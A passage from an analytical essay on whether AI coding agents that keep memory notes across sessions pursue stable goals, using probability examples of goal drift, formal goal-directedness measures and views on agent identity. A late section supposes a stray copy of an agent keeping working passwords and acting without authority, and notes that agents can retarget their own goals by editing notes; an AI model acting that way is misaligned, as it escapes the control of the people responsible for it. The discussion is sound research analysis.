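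Piccione and Rubinstein also mention a reading from John Isbell's 1957 work that fits AI sessions well. The "driver" could be an organisation whose members share the same interests but act at different times and can't communicate properly. The organisation looks forgetful even if none of its members is. A memory store gives successive AI sessions a way to communicate that these members lack.

But Isbell's members all have the same goal, and the driver wants to get home whichever intersection he is at, so his piece of paper only has to make up for a missing fact. An inconsistent policy has a further problem, because its goal may change from one session to the next.

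### Two goals and ten sessions

Suppose an agent works on the same program for ten sessions. In each session it pursues one of two goals, making the program faster (A) or making its code simpler to read (B), and work towards one often undoes work towards the other. Without notes, the policy picks A or B with equal probability each time. The chance that all ten sessions pick the same goal is

2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512, or about 0.002.

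Now suppose the first session writes down the goal it picked. Each later session reads the note and follows it with probability 0.9, a figure chosen for illustration, and otherwise pursues the other goal. The probability that all nine later sessions follow the note, so that all ten agree, is 0.9^9, or about 0.39. With the note, full agreement is almost 200 times as likely as without it, even though the policy's weights haven't changed. Most ten-session projects would still include at least one session that pursued the other goal. If the policy followed notes 99% of the time, the chance of full agreement would be 0.91.

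How long the sessions keep agreeing depends on what happens to the note afterwards. If nobody changes it, sessions ten and one hundred each match session one with probability 0.9, because a lapse affects only the session in which it happens.

Suppose instead that each session rewrites the note to fit what it actually did. Each session now matches the one before it with probability 0.9 and switches goals with probability 0.1. Session ten matches session one only if the number of switches in between is even, which has a probability of

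(1 + 0.8^9) / 2, or about 0.57.

| | All ten sessions agree | Session 10 matches session 1 | Session 100 matches session 1 | Average number of the ten that match session 1, counting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| First note never changed | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| Note rewritten every session | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 7.2 |

The chance of full agreement is the same with either kind of note, because both require nine sessions in a row to follow what they read. But when sessions rewrite the note, a lapse becomes the new instruction, and the agent keeps to the new goal for ten sessions on average before switching again. This is the simplest form of goal drift, though drift in real agents may have other causes. Comparing only neighbouring sessions would miss this drift and even make the rewritten note seem more reliable. Neighbours agree 90% of the time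 with the rewritten note, while two later neighbours agree only 82% of the time with the unchanged note, because either one can lapse without the other.

The rewriting sessions keep an accurate log of what they worked on, which is what we would normally want. But an accurate log is a bad way to preserve a goal, because it also records lapses from that goal.

Rewriting the note less often slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If one session in ten, chosen at random, rewrites the note, session ten matches session one with probability 0.84, but the probability falls to 0.56 by session one hundred.

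### What has to go right

To see what the note depends on, suppose that only the first session tries to record its goal. Let *w* be the probability that it does so, *s* the probability that the note survives unchanged until a given later session, *f* the probability that this session finds it, and *c* the probability that the session follows the note once found. If any of the first three steps fails, the later session picks a goal at random. It then matches the first session with probability

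1/2 + *w* × *s* × *f* × (*c* − 1/2).

If *w*, *s* or *f* is zero, or if *c* is one half, the note has no effect, so the goal must be written, found, followed and protected from rewriting. Because the factors multiply, small weaknesses compound. With all four at 0.9, the chance of a match is 0.79. If everything else works but each session finds the note only half the time, each session matches with probability 0.70, and the chance that all ten sessions agree drops from 0.39 to 0.04.

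The agent decides what is worth saving, so it may not record a goal that seems obvious during a session. Claude Code's own notes fall into four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections from the user, ongoing project matters, and where to find outside information. A goal would fit best among the project notes, which, according to Anthropic, cover work, deadlines and decisions that Claude can't work out from the code or its history. A goal can also be lost when software summarises a long conversation to make room for more text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later".

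An agent can also leave a record without meaning to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows a reader that the page was once unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what comes next. They also trained simple learning agents to find a goal on a grid. An agent that had 16 adjustable weights per action and could see the shortest path earned more reward than an agent that had 64 and could not see it. Nobody had told the agents to use the path as memory. Some of the benefit was probably guidance rather than memory, though, because a visible shortest path also points towards the goal.

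Finding a note is hardest when the agent has to search for it. A session might record that nothing should go out before a legal review, and a later request to "push the update" would contain none of the note's key words. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) tests this problem with TriggerBench, in which a user states a constraint early, talks about other things, and then says something that makes the constraint relevant. A standard search-based memory reached 51.62% accuracy. The paper also cites Lin and colleagues' finding that systems that keep whichever memories seem most useful systematically forget constraints. Files that load at the start of every session avoid the search, but the amount that loads can be limited. If Claude's index of notes grows past its size limit, the software returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because the next session won't load the excess.

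There is fairly good evidence that agents follow plain instructions they find. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 438 programming tasks with and without instruction files. The agents followed the instructions well, testing more and exploring more of the code. But the files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed, and they raised costs by more than 20% on average. A note can therefore make an agent's behaviour more uniform without helping it complete more tasks.

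An agent follows a note less reliably when it has to work out what the note implies. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents misuse their memories, includes a user who dislikes cooking for a date because of the preparation and cleaning up. The agent avoids suggesting a home-cooked meal, but one of its alternatives is a relaxed cooking class. Designers may also deliberately give stored intentions low priority. In the system described in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), actions the agent proposes from its current situation come first, and actions based on stored intentions are included only if there is room. However, a stored intention stays active until the agent has acted on it.

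Protection from changes is the condition that ordinary work is most likely to break. Claude's memory files remain until the user or Claude edits or deletes them, so Claude can change the notes it depends on. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory* (2026) cites a study in which people edited four out of five instruction sets after creating them. Many such edits presumably keep files accurate, so forbidding all changes would let files go out of date.

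One solution is to store the goal and the progress separately. In an Anthropic experiment, a first agent turned a product description into a task list, and later sessions worked through it one feature at a time. According to ZenML, a company that keeps a database of such projects, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had over 200 features, each with test steps and a status initially set to failing. A session could mark a feature as passing without changing the feature's description. The list was in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries there than in ordinary formatted text. In the example above, this separation raises *s* because each session can report what it did without editing the goal.

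### When notes make matters worse

The harm a stale note does depends on how completely the reader relies on it. If a mark were left on the driver's paper from the night before, he would take the first exit and get a payoff of 0, when even never exiting would have given him 1. If this happens on a fraction *s* of nights, his average payoff with the paper is 4(1 − *s*), so he still does better with the paper than without it unless the old mark is there on at least two nights in three.

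Conflicting notes can leave an agent less consistent than it would be with none. Suppose that a policy without notes picks the goal its user wants, A, in 80% of sessions, so that two sessions agree 68% of the time. If it instead has one note in favour of A and another in favour of B, and chooses between them arbitrarily, two sessions agree only half the time, and the share that pursue A falls to 50%. Such conflicts can easily arise, since instructions may come from the user, the project and the company, in separate files. Claude Code loads personal rules before project rules, but Anthropic says that neither set overrides the other.

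A single clear note can do more damage than two conflicting ones. The same policy picks the unwanted goal, B, in 20% of sessions, so without notes the chance that ten sessions in a row all pursue B is about one in ten million. If the first session writes down its goal and each later session follows the note with probability 0.9, that chance rises to 0.2 × 0.9^9, or about 8%. A tester who ran the policy many times without its notes would correctly find that it pursues B a fifth of the time, but could wrongly conclude that these lapses never build on one another.

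A note can also be true but not apply to the decision the agent is making. For example, *MemSyco-Bench* identifies the error of applying one user's tolerance for uncertainty to a decision that affects a whole group. An agent that makes this error every time is still acting consistently.

### Records of facts and records of ends

The driver's mark stored the fact that he had already passed an exit, which helped him because he already wanted to get home. Facts alone would not make the policy that picks A or B at random act consistently. Suppose its notes described every file in the program accurately but favoured neither goal. Each session would do better at whatever it had picked, and might undo the work of sessions with a conflicting goal more efficiently, but the chance that all ten would pick the same goal would still be 0.002.

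Most current agent memory is of this factual kind. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) observes that existing systems mostly write notes about past interactions and retrieve them when they seem relevant, rather than holding on to commitments until it is time to act on them. Psychologists call the second ability *prospective memory*. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026), a design proposal for long-running agents, says that a record of a commitment should include the intended action, the conditions under which the intention stays valid, an expiry or review date, and a history of revisions. These details would help with two of the problems above, since an expiry date limits the harm from a stale note and a revision history shows whether someone has changed the goal.

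A single note can record both a fact and a goal. When Claude played Pokémon, a video game in which players train creatures to fight, its notes included "Pikachu has gained 8 levels toward the target of 10". The 8 records progress, and the 10 is the goal of the training. After its context was cleared, Claude reread its notes and continued training sequences that lasted hours. With only the first number, it would have known how many levels Pikachu had gained but not whether to keep training it.

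Often, though, we can't tell from a record's wording whether it sets a goal. Suppose a log shows that 40 of a project's 60 files now use a new library. A model that tends to finish what others have started will probably convert the other 20, while a model without that tendency would treat the line only as a description of the code. Schuurmans's machine kept its next instruction and its data in the same memory, and an entry was the instruction because the loop sent it to the model as a prompt. An agent's notes usually have no fixed division between instructions and data, so whether an entry works as a goal depends on the policy that reads it.

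As with Otto's notebook, changing a fact in the record changes only the route to the goal, whereas changing an entry that sets the goal changes the goal itself. Consistency alone does not make a system goal-directed, since a policy that copied the same useless sentence into a file every session would also be consistent. A measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) instead quantifies how much better a goal predicts the policy's choices than chance does.

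## How would one test whether the combined system pursues a goal?

MEG and several other formal tests of goal-directedness build on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett calls this strategy the *intentional stance*. To predict a chess program's next move, for example, we assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and ask which move would be rational. In the *physical stance*, we instead predict what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of physics.

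*Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts as an intentional system anything that the intentional stance can predict and explain, "whatever its innards". By that standard, the test is whether ascribing a goal to a model and a file together predicts what they will do. In principle, the goal can be in the file while the ability to pursue it is in the model's weights. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's idea to AI safety, recommends debating how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, not whether it "is" one.

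If we apply it loosely, though, the stance fits everything. We could say that a stone falls because it wants to reach the ground. A useful test has to compare the prediction we get by assuming a goal with the prediction from a simpler explanation.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a *device* by stating which output follows which input, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. The stone makes a poor agent because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature". The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network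 as a device would take a very long list of numbers, but the goal of winning is easy to state.

The network maps positions to moves by a fixed rule, just as a language model's policy maps text to actions. So even if Carlsmith's sceptic is right that a trained model is only a policy, the best description of what that policy does may still be that it pursues a goal.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to be an agent or a device. Let *M*_g be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over many possible agents, and *M*_d the same for many possible devices. By Bayes' rule,

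P(agent | actions) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The test compared devices that react to whatever is in front of the triangle and to its last move with agents that head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the test classified it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. The test still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach.

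In another run, the triangle set out for one balloon but turned towards a different one before getting there. This path was about a trillion times as probable for a device as for an agent with a single fixed goal. Orseau and colleagues then let the possible agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) after *t* steps, and the path became about 700 trillion times as probable for an agent as for a device. By this test, a system can change its goal and still count as an agent, as long as it does so rarely.

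How rare a change of goal is depends on whether we count actions or sessions. In the ten-session example, the policy without notes picks goal A or goal B afresh each session. If each session contains hundreds of actions, changes are rare relative to the number of actions, and the test would probably classify the policy as an agent that sometimes changes its goal between sessions. That describes the actions reasonably well, but it doesn't tell us whether any goal lasts from one session to the next. To find out, we would have to treat each session as a single choice. The policy then resembles a triangle that moved at random. Neither kind of description fitted that triangle's path well, and the test gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device.

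### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between two categories with a score. They start with a candidate goal, written as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then consider imaginary decision makers who achieve this goal to every possible degree, from hopelessly to perfectly, but who are otherwise as random as they can be. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The score takes whichever of these decision makers best predicts the real policy, and compares its predictions with those of someone who gives every option the same probability:

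MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the real policy, π′ is an imaginary one, *d* is a decision, *x* is what the policy observes before deciding, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, E_π averages over the real policy's behaviour, and the logarithms are natural.

Imagine a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary mouse that predicts it best also does so with probability 0.8, which gives an average log probability of

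0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50.

Guessing at random gives log(1/2), or about −0.69. The difference is the mouse's score, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score the same, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether it secures the outcome or prevents it.

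A system gets a lower goal-directedness score when the goal it is tested against is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they lengthened the region from one square to four, the best possible policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a policy was more likely to succeed by luck. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when the calculation could search for the goal that best fitted the policy, since the policy still headed for the nearest part of the region. An instruction to "improve the program" would be a similarly easy goal. Almost any competent work satisfies it, so satisfying it is weak evidence that the system is pursuing it.

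### The consistent follower of notes

Without notes, the policy in the ten-session example scores 0 for "achieve A", since it picks A half the time. If the first session's note names A, each later session follows it with probability 0.9 and scores log 2 − 0.325, or about 0.37, for "achieve A". The nine later sessions score 3.3 in total, so their choices are typically about 27 times as probable under this goal as under chance. By this measure, the policy pursues neither goal on its own but pursues A when combined with its note.

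The result changes if we look at many projects. The first session picks B as often as A, so half the notes name A and half name B. Across projects, the later sessions pursue A half the time, and "achieve A" scores 0 again. But "do what the note says" scores 0.37 per choice. An analyst can find this only by including the note among the variables that define the goal. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about any agent that receives an instruction.

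| Share of notes that name A | Score for "achieve A" | Score for "do what the note says" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Someone who watches a single project, where the note always names A, sees only the last row and can't tell the two goals apart. This allows a rival interpretation, in which the policy always followed notes and chose at random without them only because it had nothing to follow.

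To predict what the tenth session of a particular project will do, we have to know that the goal written in its note is A, and then work out how a competent programmer would pursue A. The prediction therefore depends on the goal even under the rival reading, which has the advantage of covering every project with a single description.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests when attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different things it senses. The goal of getting food reveals what these behaviours have in common, which a physiological account is unlikely to do. For the combined system, a goal adds little if the agent simply carries out the next item on a list in every session, because following the list already explains what the sessions have in common. A goal helps if the agent gets around obstacles that no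 note mentions, because "it follows the note" doesn't predict how it will do so.

The score for "do what the note says" has to compare the work with the note as the session found it, because a session that may rewrite the note can always make it match the work.

### Would the behaviour adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would adapt if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

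"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse should choose right. An experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually moves the wrong way. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the change, should choose left. In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

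Kenton and colleagues picture the mouse playing many rounds and adapting based on earlier ones. A policy with frozen weights generally can't do this, so they hold that a policy trained by trial and error is usually not an agent after training, although the training process is. A thermostat fails for a similar reason. If someone changed the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold.

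Notes let an AI agent carry lessons from one session to the next. Suppose a setting that used to speed up a program starts to slow it down. A model may notice this during a session and try something else, but without a record it begins the next session with the old expectation. If the model writes down what it found, it can choose differently from the start of later sessions. The model and its notes can therefore pass a test of adaptation across sessions that the frozen model alone would fail. The goal has to last too, or the model may later use the discovery for some other purpose.

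One of Kenton and colleagues' examples also bears on the rival reading. In *actor-critic* learning, a critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The actor by itself only tries to follow the critic's estimates. If the effects of its actions changed but the estimates didn't, it would choose the same actions as before. Yet the actor and critic together try to influence the world and the reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate at different levels of detail. In the same way, a model could merely follow notes while the model and the notes together pursue A. The comparison isn't exact, because a critic revises its estimates as it learns, whereas a note stays the same until someone or something rewrites it.

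### Editing the note

An *intervention test* changes one part of a system to see whether the system's behaviour changes as one would expect if it had a given goal. Editing half the notes to name B would move a project from the last row of the scoring table above to the first, where the two goals have different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that only happen to fit past behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

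Suppose ten sessions have all worked on making a program faster, and we want to know why. We could make many copies of the project, change the record in some of them, and run one new session in each. The result should depend on where the preference for making the program faster comes from.

| Change to the record | If the weights favour A | If one note supplies A | If several records supply A |
|---|---|---|---|
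| Erase the note | A | A or B equally often | A |
| Change "A" to "B" in the note | A | B nine times in ten | Depends on which record the session trusts |
| Erase all notes and undo all the work | A | A or B equally often | A or B equally often |

In the last column, the goal might also appear in a task list, in descriptions of past changes and in half-finished code. Erasing one note would then make little difference, and a session might even recreate it from the other records. The final row therefore undoes the work as well, because a session that finds most of the program already rewritten for speed may guess the goal without reading any notes.

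Each session in the experiment needs its own fresh copy. Otherwise the first session after an erasure would pick a goal and write it down, and later sessions would follow it. The system would soon look consistent again, though half the time its new goal would be B. A single session is also weak evidence, since it would pick A half the time by chance. If ten sessions, each in a separate copy with erased notes, all picked A, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in a thousand tries.

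Experimenters can also keep the goal the same and change a fact. If a note recommends a software library that no longer works, a system that pursues the goal should look for a replacement, while one that follows the note literally may keep trying the broken library. This test helps apply Bennett's condition because it shows whether the goal predicts anything that the note's wording does not.

Experiments on a language model show why such changes need careful controls. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, find its way through grids described in text. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. This suggests that the model responded to the task rather than to accidental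 features of the layout. In a different grid, where it had to collect a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that weren't on a best route went towards the key.

The model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with the useless key, so success rates alone would have hidden most of the key's influence. A note could distract a session in a similar way. A session that works on B after reading an edited note may be following an instruction, or it may be drawn to something the note mentions. Experimenters could check by adding a note that mentions B but contains no instruction to work on it.

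They also need to record both what a session tries to do and what it achieves. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. A session that tries to speed up the program but slows it down has still followed a note that names A. An agent's false beliefs can also mislead an observer. Someone who didn't know that the game-playing agent's notes were wrong might have concluded that the agent wanted to fall into the trap.

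### Does the system return to its course?

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) offers a test that doesn't require identifying which part of a system is the agent. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of end states, and continues to do so when disturbed. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it optimizes.

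Flint imagines a sealed building site with its workers, materials and blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the workers replace them the next day. By contrast, if someone moves one of several billiard balls in motion, the balls are likely to come to rest in a new arrangement, with no tendency to return to the old one.

An AI agent that works on a repository resembles the building site. We could undo some of its work between sessions and see whether later sessions redo it. If a lasting note names A, they probably will. Without a note, some sessions will pick B and may undo even more of the work. Erasing the note in the middle of a project might make the system switch to B and keep pursuing it.

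On this view, it would be a mistake to ask whether the model or the note does the optimizing. Flint discusses a person who is trying to make money and couldn't do so without a liver. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system that needs the liver, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver does the optimizing.

Flint also calls some systems *retargetable*, meaning that a tiny change can give them a new target while they remain optimizing systems. Changing a few memory cells could make a robot carry a vase to a different place, whereas no such change would generally make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. Replacing "A" with "B" in a notes file is a change of this kind. Carrying the vase doesn't normally alter the robot's goal, but an AI agent often edits its notes as part of its work, so it could retarget itself by accident.

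This test is easy to pass, since even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system. Flint treats the difference between systems as one of degree. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so the system with the robot can recover from more kinds of disturbance. For AI agents, varying the disturbances to see which ones the sessions can overcome would therefore be informative. However, there is no agreed threshold, and *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers working on the problem, notes that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted.

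### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that tests like MEG measure only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their objections concerns a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so MEG gives a score of 0 both to a mouse that is searching for cheese and to one that is wandering. This objection isn't very damaging, because MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal.

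The objection about *granularity*, or how finely we describe a goal, is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Writing a goal down often doesn't settle such questions. "Make the program faster" leaves open whether to speed up its start or its calculations, and whether it may use more memory. If ten sessions read the same note and interpreted it differently, an analyst could find one shared goal by describing it broadly, or several by describing it narrowly.

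Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG's framework suits only a single agent. They imagine two mice that decide at the same moment, each taking the other's decision into account. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the framework doesn't allow, and the methods that can handle such cases quickly come to require too much computation. Sessions that run one after another avoid this problem because each reads only what earlier ones wrote, but agents that use a shared store at the same time may run into it.

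Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism of attempts to find goals inside a model is more favourable to the idea of a combined system. If a mouse learns to look for something yellow, it is looking for cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. They conclude that the environment partly defines an agent's goal. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program couldn't identify a network's task from its weights. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with classifiers applied to activity inside language models, but these distinguished between training methods rather than particular goals.

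A test can be useful even if its result depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. The predictions can still turn out to be wrong. Whether erasing a note changes what later sessions do doesn't depend on how anyone defines a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints, and editing the notes in copies of a project is close to that.

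MacDermott and colleagues themselves describe limits of MEG. To compute it, an analyst must be able to run different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The calculation may need too much computing power for large systems. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early decision leads them into different situations.

The choice of variables is a more basic difficulty. If a policy's actions themselves count as the outcome, any deterministic policy can get the highest possible score, because its goal can always be described as doing exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. But if analysts leave out the outcome a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

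This choice is especially awkward for notes, because the policy writes many of them itself. A policy that copied the same useless sentence into a file every session could get the highest possible score for the goal "the file contains this sentence". Kenton and colleagues' test might show that the policy isn't pursuing this goal, since it would probably keep writing the sentence the same way even if the file stopped saving it. Scoring the program's speed is more informative than scoring the contents of the notes, because writing "faster" in a file doesn't make the program faster. Even then, the score depends on whether the analyst counts the notes as something the policy observes, something it produces, or part of the system under test.

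## Does the goal belong to the model, the stored record or the two together?

In the ten-session example, a note in a file names goal A, making a program faster, and most later sessions work on A. Because the model does the work but the file holds the instruction, A could be the model's goal, the file's, or the goal of both together. It could also be a mistake to assume that A belongs to anything.

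### The candidates

The simplest answer is that the goal belongs to the model. The model produces everything the agent does, and stored notes only add to the text it reads. *Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) states the premise behind this answer: "Memory is just another form of context." A user who types "make the program faster" does not become part of the model, so it would be odd if a file containing the same words did.

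Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, note that people commonly equate an agent with a model plus its *harness*, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands. They think this is a good account of what is producing the behaviour now, but it doesn't specify what has to stay the same for two runs, months apart, to be runs of the same agent.

Their own answer to that question is the record. They define the lasting agent as

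*P* = (*I*, *M*, *B*),

where *I* is a stored description of its identity (its name, relationships and values), *M* is its memory, including unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", meaning its code, prompts and tools. The model, the harness and the computer are all replaceable. So are the chat accounts through which people reach the agent. If it lost every one of them, it would still exist but be temporarily unreachable. Zhao and Zhao use "identity" in a functional sense and make no claim about consciousness.

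In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described *language agents*, programs that repeatedly call a language model to pursue goals written in ordinary language. They compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex. One or more files list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations, and the sentences in them count as beliefs or desires because of how the program uses them. The program has the model summarise what the agent observes, saves the summary among the beliefs, and then prompts the model for a plan based on the beliefs and desires. On this account, a sentence that the program never sent to the model would be neither a belief nor a desire.

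Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each resident starts with a written backstory, and the program adds each day's experiences to a stream of memories that the model uses to plan the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances. GPT-3.5 Turbo ran all the residents, but they had different goals, so it would be hard to explain Sam's campaign by attributing the goal of winning an election to the model.

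Chalmers, who helped to invent Otto and his notebook, gives a similar answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). According to Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers considers four things that a user might be talking to: the model, a copy of it running on particular hardware, a virtual instance, and a thread of conversation. Chalmers favours "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". In Chalmers's view, these are at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", where the prefix leaves open whether they have genuine minds. He also draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home.

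Congdon objects that this focuses on the mechanics of conversation and leaves out experience, but that omission matters less for a question about goals. A bigger difficulty is that a conversation ends, while the agents discussed here carry notes from one session to many others. If we counted all the sessions that read the same notes as one long thread, it would split into parallel strands whenever several sessions read them at once.

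Perrier and Bennett doubt that there is a stable agent at all. They think an observer must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings, follow it over time, recognise it in a later run and describe it without contradiction. Language models make this difficult because they keep nothing between calls, choose their words partly at random, react strongly to small changes in wording, and deal with the world only through text. A memory store helps, but the model's next answer can still contradict it.

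People and companies are inconsistent too, but Perrier and Bennett argue that a person persists however anyone describes them and that legal practices hold a company together, whereas a language agent has nothing comparable. They don't oppose using these agents, but they want developers to measure how stable each one is. They accept that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question.

### Replacing the model

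Three changes help to separate these views: replacing the model, copying the record and erasing the record.

| What the agent is | Replace the model | Copy the record | Erase the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A new agent | Still one agent | The same agent, with less to read |
| The record | The same agent | Two copies with a shared history | No agent left |
| The pair | A partly new agent | Two agents | A model that has lost its goal |
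| The memory thread | Probably the same agent | A thread that branches | The end of the thread |
| Nothing stable | No clear answer | No clear answer | No stable agent to lose |

Experiments can show which of the three changes alters the goal pursued in later sessions, but they can't refute these conclusions, which follow from how each view defines an agent.

Zhao and Zhao have made the first change. They moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. The identity record, the memory, the version of the code and the numbers of 22 past tasks all survived. But the agent had no unfinished task when it changed models, so they did not test whether the new model would continue a project the old one had started.

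A further experiment did include an unfinished task. Codex calculated a subtotal from three ledger entries, another AI system, Muse, multiplied it, and Codex then recalled the result. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that stayed with Codex. But a conventional program resumed the task and gave each system its next step, so neither system had to read a note and decide to continue when it could have done something else. Zhao and Zhao say their results do not show that behaviour stays the same after a swap.

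*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) locates an agent's identity in its files but defines continuity by behaviour. Two states of an agent are continuous if their probabilities of giving each possible response to the same input differ by less than some threshold. By this standard, replacing the model could end the agent even if every file survived.

In the ten-session example, the original model follows the note 90% of the time, which gives a MEG score of 0.37 per choice for "achieve A". A replacement model that followed it 99% of the time would score 0.64, and one that followed it 60% of the time would score 0.02. In every case the later sessions pursue A because the note in the record names it, but how reliably they pursue it depends on the model that reads the note.

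### Copying the record

Someone could copy the whole project, notes included, and run the same model on both copies. If nobody changes the notes, sessions in the two copies agree on a goal 82% of the time, however long the projects run. If each session rewrites its copy of the note to match what it did, agreement is still 82% immediately after the split, but it falls to 63% by the third session and to 51%, barely better than chance, by the ninth. The model is the same throughout, so the model alone can't explain why the projects diverge.

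Even two identical notes may specify different outcomes. "Make this program faster" refers to whichever program is stored with the note, so each copy of the agent works on its own program and might be indifferent to the other program.

Zhao and Zhao are more concerned with which copy may act. If both copies hold the same name, memories and passwords, both could send the same payment. Their system therefore disables the old copy before the new one starts, and they insist that copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority. They also admit that this protection depends on cooperation. It doesn't cover a stray copy with working passwords, which would still read the note and pursue A. Assigning authority to one copy therefore settles who is responsible for the work without determining what any copy will try to do.

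Perrier and Bennett describe a harder case, in which two agents use the same model but their memory stores only partly overlap. They think it is unclear whether these are two agents or two views of one system. We can predict the agents' goals without settling this. If both agents can read the note about A, both will probably work on A. If only one can read it, the other may work on something else.

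### Erasing the record

Menon argues that deleting a typical AI agent's memory store entirely destroys its identity. By contrast, Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who could not form new memories, still responded to music, took part in religious services and carried out complex tasks he had learned before. In Menon's view, human identity has several supports, and some can survive when others fail. Menon's software gives AI agents a second support by keeping a file about the agent's character separate from its log of past events.

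This understates what the weights retain, since a model's skills and trained habits are rather like what Jimmie kept. The agent loses whatever distinguished it from every other agent running on the same model, including its goal if the policy has no lasting preference between A and B.

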